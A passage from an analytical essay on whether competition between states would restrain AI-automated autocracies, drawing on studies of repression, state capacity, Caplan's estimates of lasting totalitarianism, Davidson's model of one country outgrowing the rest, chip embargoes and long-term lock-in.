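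Evidence from recent decades gives little support to the idea that external threats protect people from their rulers. Artabe, Chapa and colleagues (2023), in *External Threats, Capacity, and Repression*, studied developing countries from 1980 to 2016. They estimated the external threat to each country using signs such as a rival, disputed territory, heavily armed neighbours who were not allies, and a recent attack. Their measure of repression covers political imprisonment, torture, disappearances and killings by the state.

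They expected threats to affect repression in two ways, one of them through state capacity, the ability of a government to collect taxes and get its decisions carried out. The total effect is

θ₁ + β₁ × θ₂

where θ₁ (theta) is the direct effect of a threat on repression, β₁ (beta) is its effect on state capacity, and θ₂ is the effect of capacity on repression. The first two turned out to be positive and the third negative. When a country's threat rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, repression rose directly by 14 per cent of a standard deviation. Stronger states were less repressive, but this offset only a small part of the increase.

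The direct effect has several plausible causes. Leaders can call their opponents foreign agents, and frightened citizens object less. Leaders may also cut popular programmes to fund the army, which provokes protests that the government then puts down. Artabe and colleagues use Ukraine after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 as an example of both effects. Its government improved tax collection and reformed the civil service, which made it easier to supervise the police, but the Russian threat also gave it a justification for acting against pro-Russian politicians.

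Their method assumes that state capacity does not itself attract or deter threats, and that they have accounted for everything else that could affect both threats and repression. Neither assumption is certain. For instance, a weak state may look like an easy target. But they got similar results with several measures of repression, including an estimate of how many people governments killed.

Automation would weaken some of these links. State capacity seems to reduce repression partly because a government that needs taxes has to consider what taxpayers want, and an automated autocrat could ignore them. It also seems to help because well-paid, well-supervised policemen are less likely to beat and rob people for their own ends. Machines might provide this benefit without any foreign threat, since they don't take bribes or hold grudges, but they would still carry out whatever abuse the ruler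 ordered.

The direct effect might also shrink. An automated autocrat would not need a foreign enemy as an excuse to arrest people, because nobody could stop him. But he would have reason to fear people who might help a foreign state get into his systems, so a hostile neighbour could still make life more dangerous for anyone with contacts abroad.

*Danger all Along* (Åsblad 2022) examines how threats affect state capacity in 117 autocracies between 1960 and 2009, measuring threat by how much neighboring countries spend on their armies. When that spending rose by one standard deviation, an autocracy's score on a widely used index of state capacity rose by about 0.19 on average. This is a modest change, since the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.8.

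The rise was larger where rulers shared more power. State capacity rose by about 0.18 in autocracies where the ruler answered to nobody and by 0.42 in those with the strongest limits on him, roughly the gap between Nigeria and Rwanda in 2009. Åsblad explains that powerful insiders resist a stronger state if the ruler alone will control it, because he could use it against them. A ruler who fears rivals also prefers loyal officials to competent ones. Libya's state capacity declined from about 1980, after Muammar Gaddafi dismantled much of the civil service and stopped recruiting senior officials on merit.

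These results suggest that a dictator surrounded by strong neighbours has some reason to tolerate colleagues with real power, because they help him build a more effective state. An automated autocrat could have a capable administration without such colleagues, since his officials would be software that could be both competent and loyal. No insiders would be able to block him. Foreign pressure would then strengthen his state without giving anyone else a say in it.

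Even today, stronger states do not necessarily treat their people better. Åsblad's index measures whether a government can tax, administer and control its territory. Rwanda scores well for a poor country, partly because its officials reach almost every village, but its government is also known for jailing critics.

### Rivalry for allies

Governments also compete for reputation, and this has sometimes led them to treat people better even when they were not bargaining for those people's labour and military service. During the Cold War, Soviet newspapers and broadcasters heavily publicized racial segregation in the United States. In 1952 the American Justice Department told the Supreme Court, in the case that led to the ban on segregated schools, that discrimination was damaging the country's foreign relations. The historian Mary Dudziak has argued that this concern helped the civil rights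 movement but also led officials to care more about appearances than about deeper change.

An automated autocrat might also want allies, and could treat his people well to attract them. This would work only if other governments or their voters cared how he treated his people, but security and investment mattered far more in the Emirati chip deals. He could also hide abuse more easily than the American South could hide segregation, which was written into law and visible to any visiting diplomat.

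People have also put pressure on rulers by leaving for rival countries. About three million people left East Germany before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to keep its workers in. An automated autocrat would not need his subjects, so he might let them leave. That could be the best thing rivalry offered them, if other countries would take them in.

### Which states would spread

Rivalry can make some kinds of state grow and others shrink or disappear, even if it changes no ruler's mind. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe described how military and economic competition can push societies towards the same technologies, whether or not their people want them. He called this military-economic adaptationism. A society that refuses a powerful technology may fall behind those that adopt it, and must then copy them or risk losing to them.

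In the 1870s Japan's new government abolished the privileges of the samurai, the country's hereditary warriors, and built a conscript army modelled on European ones. Poland did not adapt in time. Its nobles had unusual freedoms, including the right of a single member of parliament to block any law, and they used them to keep taxes low and the army small. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the country among themselves between 1772 and 1795, and it disappeared from the map for over a century. Most Poles were serfs without these freedoms, but the system did limit the king's power, and competition between states destroyed it.

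If automated states are stronger than states that keep people involved in policing, fighting and government, competition could spread automation. A commander who waits for a human to approve each shot may lose to one who doesn't. The pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe would affect democracies too. An elected government might automate one important decision after another, each for a good military reason, until voters had little bargaining power left.

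How fast this happened would depend on how much human involvement slows growth. Suppose a fully automated economy grows by 10 per cent a year. If a state that keeps people in important jobs grows by 9 per cent, its economy will still be about three quarters the size of the automated one after 30 years, and it can probably defend itself, perhaps with allies. If it grows by only 5 per cent, its economy will be a quarter of the size.

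Conquest is also rarer than in Poland's time. Since 1945 governments have mostly respected existing borders, as Åsblad notes, and many weak states have survived next to strong ones. Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows this may not last. While it does, less automated states could fall behind without disappearing, and competition would work mainly through imitation and trade.

Competition can favour automation without favouring autocracy. A democracy could automate its army and factories and keep its elections, courts and free press. Its government would still have fewer reasons to fear its citizens than governments have now, so citizens' protection would depend more on those institutions and on who controlled the machines. Dafoe's argument implies that states would automate, but not that all of them would become autocracies.

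### Whether open societies would stay ahead

Democracies may have an advantage in this competition, because people who can criticise, publish and start companies freely seem better at finding new ideas. Acemoglu, Robinson and two co-authors estimated in 2019 that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20 per cent over 25 years. That is roughly 0.7 per cent a year, which would offset most of the growth lost to safeguards in the example of a state growing at 9 per cent instead of 10.

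The Soviet Union's lack of openness often harmed it. Stalin let the agronomist Trofim Lysenko outlaw genetics in 1948, which set Soviet biology back by many years. From the late 1960s Soviet planners had their engineers copy IBM computers instead of developing their own designs, and the country never caught up.

Research on China complicates the idea that rivalry pushes rulers to grant more freedom. In the 2023 article *AI-tocracy*, the economist Martin Beraja and three colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition software after political unrest. The companies that won these contracts then developed more new products, including for commercial customers. So repression helped pay for innovation, at least in the technology the police wanted. The small gap between the best American and Chinese models also suggests that political freedom is not essential to building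 good AI.

The case for open societies depends largely on research being done by people. A dictator who wants good physicists must let them read foreign journals, argue with their superiors and travel, and they may then start to question his rule. Andrei Sakharov helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, but by 1968 he was writing about the need for intellectual freedom, and the government eventually sent him into internal exile. If AI systems did the research, a ruler could let them read and discuss everything inside a closed laboratory while censoring everyone else, so he could advance science without risking this kind of dissent.

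Some advantages of openness might survive automation. Dictators often get bad information because the people around them are afraid to tell them the truth. A ruler could ask his AI systems instead, but he might train them, deliberately or not, to tell him what he wants to hear. Without a free press or independent scientists, nobody outside his government could point out his mistakes. Research would still need real-world trials, where patients, customers and competing firms find faults that a laboratory misses.

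If machines did most of the research, the speed of progress would depend more on how much computing power a country had. Democracies now have an advantage because the United States has most of that power and its allies make most of the equipment. But this advantage comes from companies, factories and export controls, and an autocracy that gained control of them would keep much of it.

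## What remains if no independent rival state is left

Sanctions, chip controls, invasions, sabotage and the example of freer neighbours all depend on another state. That state must be strong enough to affect the regime and willing to do so. It must also be governed differently, or its influence would do little for the people living under the regime. AI could undermine all of these conditions.

### Why past totalitarian regimes ended

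Bryan Caplan considered how long totalitarian regimes can last in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He uses "totalitarian" for regimes that try to remake human nature by force, such as Stalin's, Hitler's and Mao's, not for dictatorships in general. He quotes George Orwell's *1984*, which lists four ways a ruling group can lose power: a foreign army conquers it, the masses revolt, a discontented middle group grows strong, or the rulers lose confidence in themselves.

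Caplan thinks that when totalitarian rule ended or softened in the twentieth century, the cause was nearly always foreign conquest or rulers' loss of confidence. Nobody inside Germany seriously threatened Hitler, and only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their regimes softened because their successors chose to soften them, as when Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers largely run their own farms. Communist rule was most secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. Caplan concludes that the regimes could have sustained totalitarian policies, but new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for them. Many historians would give the Soviet Union's economic troubles more weight. Caplan also concedes that there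 are few cases, and that the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc counts as only one.

He thinks the successors changed course mainly because they could compare their own societies with freer ones, where people were obviously richer and happier. Senior officials were the most likely to see this for themselves. A regime could cut off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it could not borrow foreign ideas. It would fall behind, and its neighbours could eventually overthrow it at little risk to themselves. A totalitarian regime therefore had to choose between exposing its future leaders to the outside world and becoming dangerously weak.

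The dilemma disappears if there is no freer world to compare with or fall behind. Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one.

He admits that these are guesses, but they have to be consistent with one another. If the risk never exceeds 25 per cent, however many countries are left, an overall risk of 5 per cent requires the number of countries to fall with a probability of at least

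(5 − 0.1) / (25 − 0.1) ≈ 0.20

Caplan must therefore think there is at least a one-in-five chance that countries will merge or conquer one another, and almost all of the risk he sees comes from those futures.

### What AI would change

In Caplan's account, the foreign example worked by making officials and successors lose faith. An automated autocracy would have few officials, so this external limit would weaken along with the domestic check.

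Caplan didn't expect better surveillance alone to make totalitarian regimes last longer, because he saw secret sceptics inside the party as the real threat. He worried more about brain scans or genetic tests that could keep sceptics out, and about drugs that could keep a leader alive indefinitely. Replacing the party with software would be simpler than screening its members this way. The ruler might not need a human successor either. 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit, describes how a dictator could put an AI system in charge of the army and police and instruct it to pursue his goals after his death.

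Isolation would also harm a ruler less if AI systems did his research, though he would still need enough computing power to keep up with his rivals. But automation would greatly reduce every danger on Orwell's list except conquest.

Backward states have not always been conquered, however, as North Korea's survival shows. An isolated, automated state with nuclear weapons might be safe even if it fell far behind.

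An automated autocracy might not be totalitarian in Caplan's sense. A ruler who didn't need his people's labour or loyalty would have little reason to remake them. Caplan thinks ordinary authoritarian regimes face only a mild form of the dilemma, because many can offer a reasonable standard of living and let people travel without much danger. A rich automated autocracy could do the same, and exposure to freer countries would then weaken it even less.

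### One state outgrows the others

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), explores how one state could come to dominate the others without attacking anyone. He calls the argument speculative. Countries have tended to grow at fairly steady rates, which leaves their relative sizes much the same. If machines could do all the work, a country could spend its output on more machines, which would produce more output, and growth could keep speeding up. In his illustration an economy's output follows

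Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

where Y0 is its starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is then k times the size of the economy, so a larger economy grows faster.

Suppose one country's economy is 50 per cent larger than another's. At today's growth rate of about 3 per cent, it is 14 years ahead. If both countries follow the same growth path, it stays 14 years ahead, but the ratio between their outputs becomes much larger once growth is fast. If output doubles every T years, the larger economy is 2^(14/T) times the size of the smaller one.

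| Time for output to double | Size of the leader relative to the other country | Leader's share of their combined output |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years (about today's rate) | 1.5 times | 60% |
| 10 years | 2.6 times | 73% |
| 5 years | 7 times | 87% |
| 2 years | 128 times | 99% |

Other countries could trade with one another and grow as a bloc, so a single country would need more than half of world output to leave them all behind. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks it could pass half, because Britain's share rose from 1 per cent to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900, and a similar eightfold gain relative to everyone else would give the United States about 72 per cent. But Britain's growth from such a small share over four centuries is poor evidence that a country with 25 per cent could take most of the world economy. The United States and its closest allies together already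 produce slightly more than half.

Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much, as Davidson acknowledges. The objection he takes most seriously is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. In the example, if copying cut the lead from 14 years to two, the leader would be only twice as large as its rivals even when output doubled every two years. Copying would also be hard to stop, because American AI companies would earn a great deal by helping German factories build robots, which would then be in Germany. The US government would have to forbid such sales, leaving the whole country poorer for a time. Davidson expects that only a very well-coordinated government would do this, perhaps as part of an American-led bloc trying to outgrow authoritarian countries, or under a small group that had seized the United States in a coup and wanted to dominate the world.

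In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a contributor to the scenario *AI 2027* argued that copying would be far too slow. People take months or years to work out how a foreign product works, and by then a country progressing a hundred times faster than normal would have replaced it. A six-month lead would equal fifty years of ordinary progress. By the formula above, a six-month lead would similarly make an economy that doubles every month 64 times as large as its follower. Davidson answered that other countries would also have capable AI and could use it to copy faster. How much that would help depends largely on how far behind their AI would be.

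Sam Winter-Levy, whose work with Nikita Lalwani on nuclear deterrence is discussed above, objected that economic size does not give a country power over a nuclear-armed one. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, and the United States can't dictate to either. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this. He thought that a country so far ahead would probably find a way to destroy its rivals' weapons before they could retaliate, but the attack would have to be almost perfect.

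History supports the doubters, since Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both faded as others caught up. *Decisive Economic Advantage* cites these examples to introduce a RAND report by Tobias Sytsma (2026) on whether AI could break the pattern. It also includes a warning that rivals with equally good AI models could still end up with very different economies.

A country whose lead would otherwise fade could make it permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country far enough ahead to claim much of the rest would have resources that others couldn't match by copying its machines. Davidson doesn't claim to know whether other countries would allow this.

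If democracies pulled ahead together, automated autocracies elsewhere would face stronger foreign pressure than they do now. But no one outside would be strong enough to pressure those democracies, whose citizens would depend entirely on their own institutions.

### A dictatorship in a supplier state

Relying on foreign suppliers to put pressure on an autocracy means assuming that they are not autocracies themselves. 80,000 Hours thinks that seizing control of a great power may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. A dictator who took over the United States would control the country with most of the world's AI computing power, and could use the powers of the Commerce Department, which got Anthropic's newest models switched off worldwide in one evening.

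Foreign suppliers could still hurt him. On Epoch AI's estimate, the United States has 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022, which leaves 28 per cent for everyone else. Suppose Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands stopped supplying it, American chips failed at 9 per cent a year and the rest of the world's computing power kept growing 2.5 times a year. The rest of the world would catch up when

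72 × e^(−0.09t) = 28 × e^(0.92t)

which is after about 11 months. If growth slowed to 30 per cent a year, it would take 2.7 years.

This is the most favourable case for foreign pressure, and a real embargo would be much harder. The rest of the world would need chip designs and factory tools from American companies, and the United States makes some advanced chips at home. Taiwan and South Korea also rely on American forces to protect them from China and North Korea, so joining an embargo would mean giving up that protection. Many of their officials would spend months hoping the dictatorship was temporary. Even if they acted at once, the dictator's police would have enough chips for many years.

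China would be the strongest remaining rival. It would have good reasons to weaken an American dictator abroad but no obvious reason to care how he treated Americans. A powerful state would still exist outside his control, but it would offer Americans neither help nor an example of a freer society.

When most customers depend on one democracy for chips and models, it can refuse to sell to a dictator. But if it becomes a dictatorship itself, those customers lose their supplier. This risk complicates the case for keeping chips and models with a few friendly suppliers. European governments that build their own data centres or switch to open-weight models weaken Washington's ability to cut off a police state, but they also keep some capacity out of reach of a future American autocrat.

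### Autocracies that supply and protect one another

Regimes under sanctions have usually had outside help. The political scientist Bryan Early, in *Busted Sanctions* (2015), distinguishes governments whose firms trade with a sanctioned country for profit from governments that send it aid for political reasons. The governments whose firms trade for profit have often been on good terms with the state imposing the sanctions. Traders in the United Arab Emirates, an American partner, did a great deal of business with Iran. Cuba relied on Soviet aid for three decades and later on cheap Venezuelan oil. Early found that extensive help of this kind makes sanctions more likely to fail.

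The profit-seekers want payment, and aid depends on a patron who can afford it, as the end of Soviet subsidies to North Korea showed. Automation could make part of the aid much cheaper. On the earlier estimate, a country of 10 million people needs at most 350 H100 chips to read every message its people send. If 9 per cent of the chips fail each year, it needs 32 replacements. A patron could therefore keep message surveillance running in fifty such countries at almost no cost to itself. It would need to supply about 1,600 H100s a year, or perhaps 3,200 Huawei chips with half the performance, which is roughly 0.2 per cent of what Huawei expects to make in 2026. Robots and camera networks would need far more chips, and the clients would still need food.

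Autocracies can help one another without being allies. In Orwell's *1984*, three totalitarian states fight a perpetual war and "prop one another up, like three sheaves of corn". Caplan explains that none of their elites would see a better way of life abroad, and each state would only have to keep up with other stagnant societies. He adds that having more independent countries increases the risk to such a system that one will liberalise and make the others look bad.

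Suppose each autocracy has the same chance of liberalising every year, whatever the others do.

| Number of autocracies | None liberalises in 100 years, at 1% a year each | None liberalises in 100 years, at 0.1% a year each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 3 | 5% | 74% |
| 50 | practically 0 | 0.7% |

Automation might well reduce the yearly chance from roughly the value in the middle column to the value in the right column, or lower. Even then, fifty separate regimes would almost certainly produce at least one freer country within a century, while three probably would not.

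The calculation fails if other autocracies step in. The Soviet Union sent tanks to end attempts at reform in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and a group of automated autocracies could do the same to a member that liberalised. But autocracies also fight each other. China and the Soviet Union had deadly clashes on their border in 1969, and China invaded communist Vietnam in 1979. If a regime asked a rival autocracy for help, the rival might prefer to see it fall.

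### How long entrenchment could last

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI as capable as people would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and build institutions that pursue them competently for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Human institutions drift because their members die and new ones interpret the rules differently, while software can run the same system indefinitely and correct errors in it.

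The simplest form of error correction is to keep several copies and restore any that differ from the majority. If each of three copies has a 1 per cent chance of corruption between checks, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two are corrupted is about 0.03 per cent. With five copies, the chance that at least three are corrupted is about 0.001 per cent. The errors would not be independent if all the copies shared the same flaw or a hacker reached them all. Keeping copies also doesn't settle what a dead ruler's instructions mean in a situation he never imagined. Finnveden and his co-authors expect that a sufficiently capable AI could handle such questions much as the ruler would have wanted.

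They do not claim that this is likely. They also assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself against outsiders. So their conclusion about millions of years applies to a regime that has already overcome external competition, and it provides little support for the idea that an automated autocracy surrounded by strong rivals could last nearly as long.

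80,000 Hours assumes more resistance. It says external competition, internal resistance and the succession of leaders have ended such regimes, and thinks advanced AI could help a dictator overcome all three. It still roughly estimates the chance of stable totalitarianism over the next century or so at below 1 per cent. The estimate assumes that if permanent rule is technically possible, a dictator who tries to achieve it has a 5 per cent chance of success. 80,000 Hours chose this low figure partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist, but it is very uncertain about the numbers.

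That assumption matters a great deal. 80,000 Hours cites the almost $1.2 trillion that NATO countries spent on their militaries in 2023 as a sign of how much other countries would do, but the United States accounted for about two thirds of it. If the dictator were American, most of that spending would be on the dictator's side, and an estimate of 5 per cent would probably be too low.

80,000 Hours' older profile, *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, put the danger below 1 per cent, much lower than Caplan's 5 per cent, which it took to be the risk of perpetual rule. Caplan was estimating the chance that a regime lasting 1,000 years or more would start at some time in the next 1,000. If that risk were spread evenly, it would be about 0.5 per cent a century. He expects world government to take a few centuries to emerge, so his figure for this century would presumably be lower still. The two estimates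 are therefore closer than they look, though they concern slightly different things and rest on different reasons. Caplan's risk comes mainly from political union, while the newer 80,000 Hours profile emphasises technology.

### World government and agreements between rivals

Caplan regards a world government as the most dangerous political development, even if it starts out democratic. He expects one to grow gradually, as the European Union grew out of a trading community. For example, governments might create a world environmental agency, and because environmental policy affects the whole economy, the agency could end up running much of what countries now decide for themselves. He also worries that exaggerated warnings of catastrophe could justify a union that later turned totalitarian, with no free country outside to weaken it by example.

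Caplan says in a note that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors, had suggested to him in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement does. Bostrom had also suggested, in a 2006 paper, that a country could subjugate the rest of the world if it made a breakthrough in a field such as AI. Caplan replied that no country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough, because modern communications would spread it. He was assuming that other countries would copy the breakthrough fast enough, which Davidson, 17 years later, was unsure they would. If copying is slow, refusing to build a world government would not prevent one from emerging by force.

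Bostrom later gave a different reason for stronger global control. As *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* summarises it, he compares technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. Most are useful or mixed, but one might be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's population as destruction in this sense. If many people could make such a weapon, for example an engineered pandemic, every country would have to stop them, and one careless government could endanger everyone. Independent states protect against a world tyranny, but they also make this kind of control harder.

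80,000 Hours accepts both arguments and does not know how to weigh them. It expects some increase in global cooperation to be worth the risk, though it recognises that a totalitarian leader could capture strong international institutions. When Caplan previewed his argument on Econlib (2005), one reader replied that a planned world federation would be safer than one that grew by accident, because it would have no foreign enemies to justify emergency powers and no army for a dictator to corrupt. Another said that governments already ignore constitutions and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go.

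Rivals can also cooperate without merging. Under a treaty signed in 1987, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites while the two countries remained adversaries. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the AI race as a game and concluded that shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control could create conditions for rivals to cooperate in limiting the technology's spread. Under such agreements, each government would keep its own army and its reasons to watch the others.

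International agreements could still weaken outside pressure on a ruler, because a government that wants his signature has a reason to keep quiet about his prisoners, but they don't always do so. In the Helsinki accords of 1975, the Soviet Union won acceptance of Europe's borders and in return promised to respect human rights. It had no intention of keeping the promise, but dissidents in Moscow and Prague formed groups to monitor compliance and passed their findings to the West. An automated autocrat could sign the same text and prevent such groups from forming.

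The protection an AI agreement offers against a dictator depends largely on whether its members can leave. Rivals that kept their own chip factories and armies could withdraw if a dictator captured the body that enforced the agreement, but they could also withdraw to build the weapon it was meant to prevent. Enforcement strict enough to stop them would need inspectors in every country and probably force to back them up. It would also be hard to tell whether a government was leaving because it feared tyranny or because it wanted to cheat.
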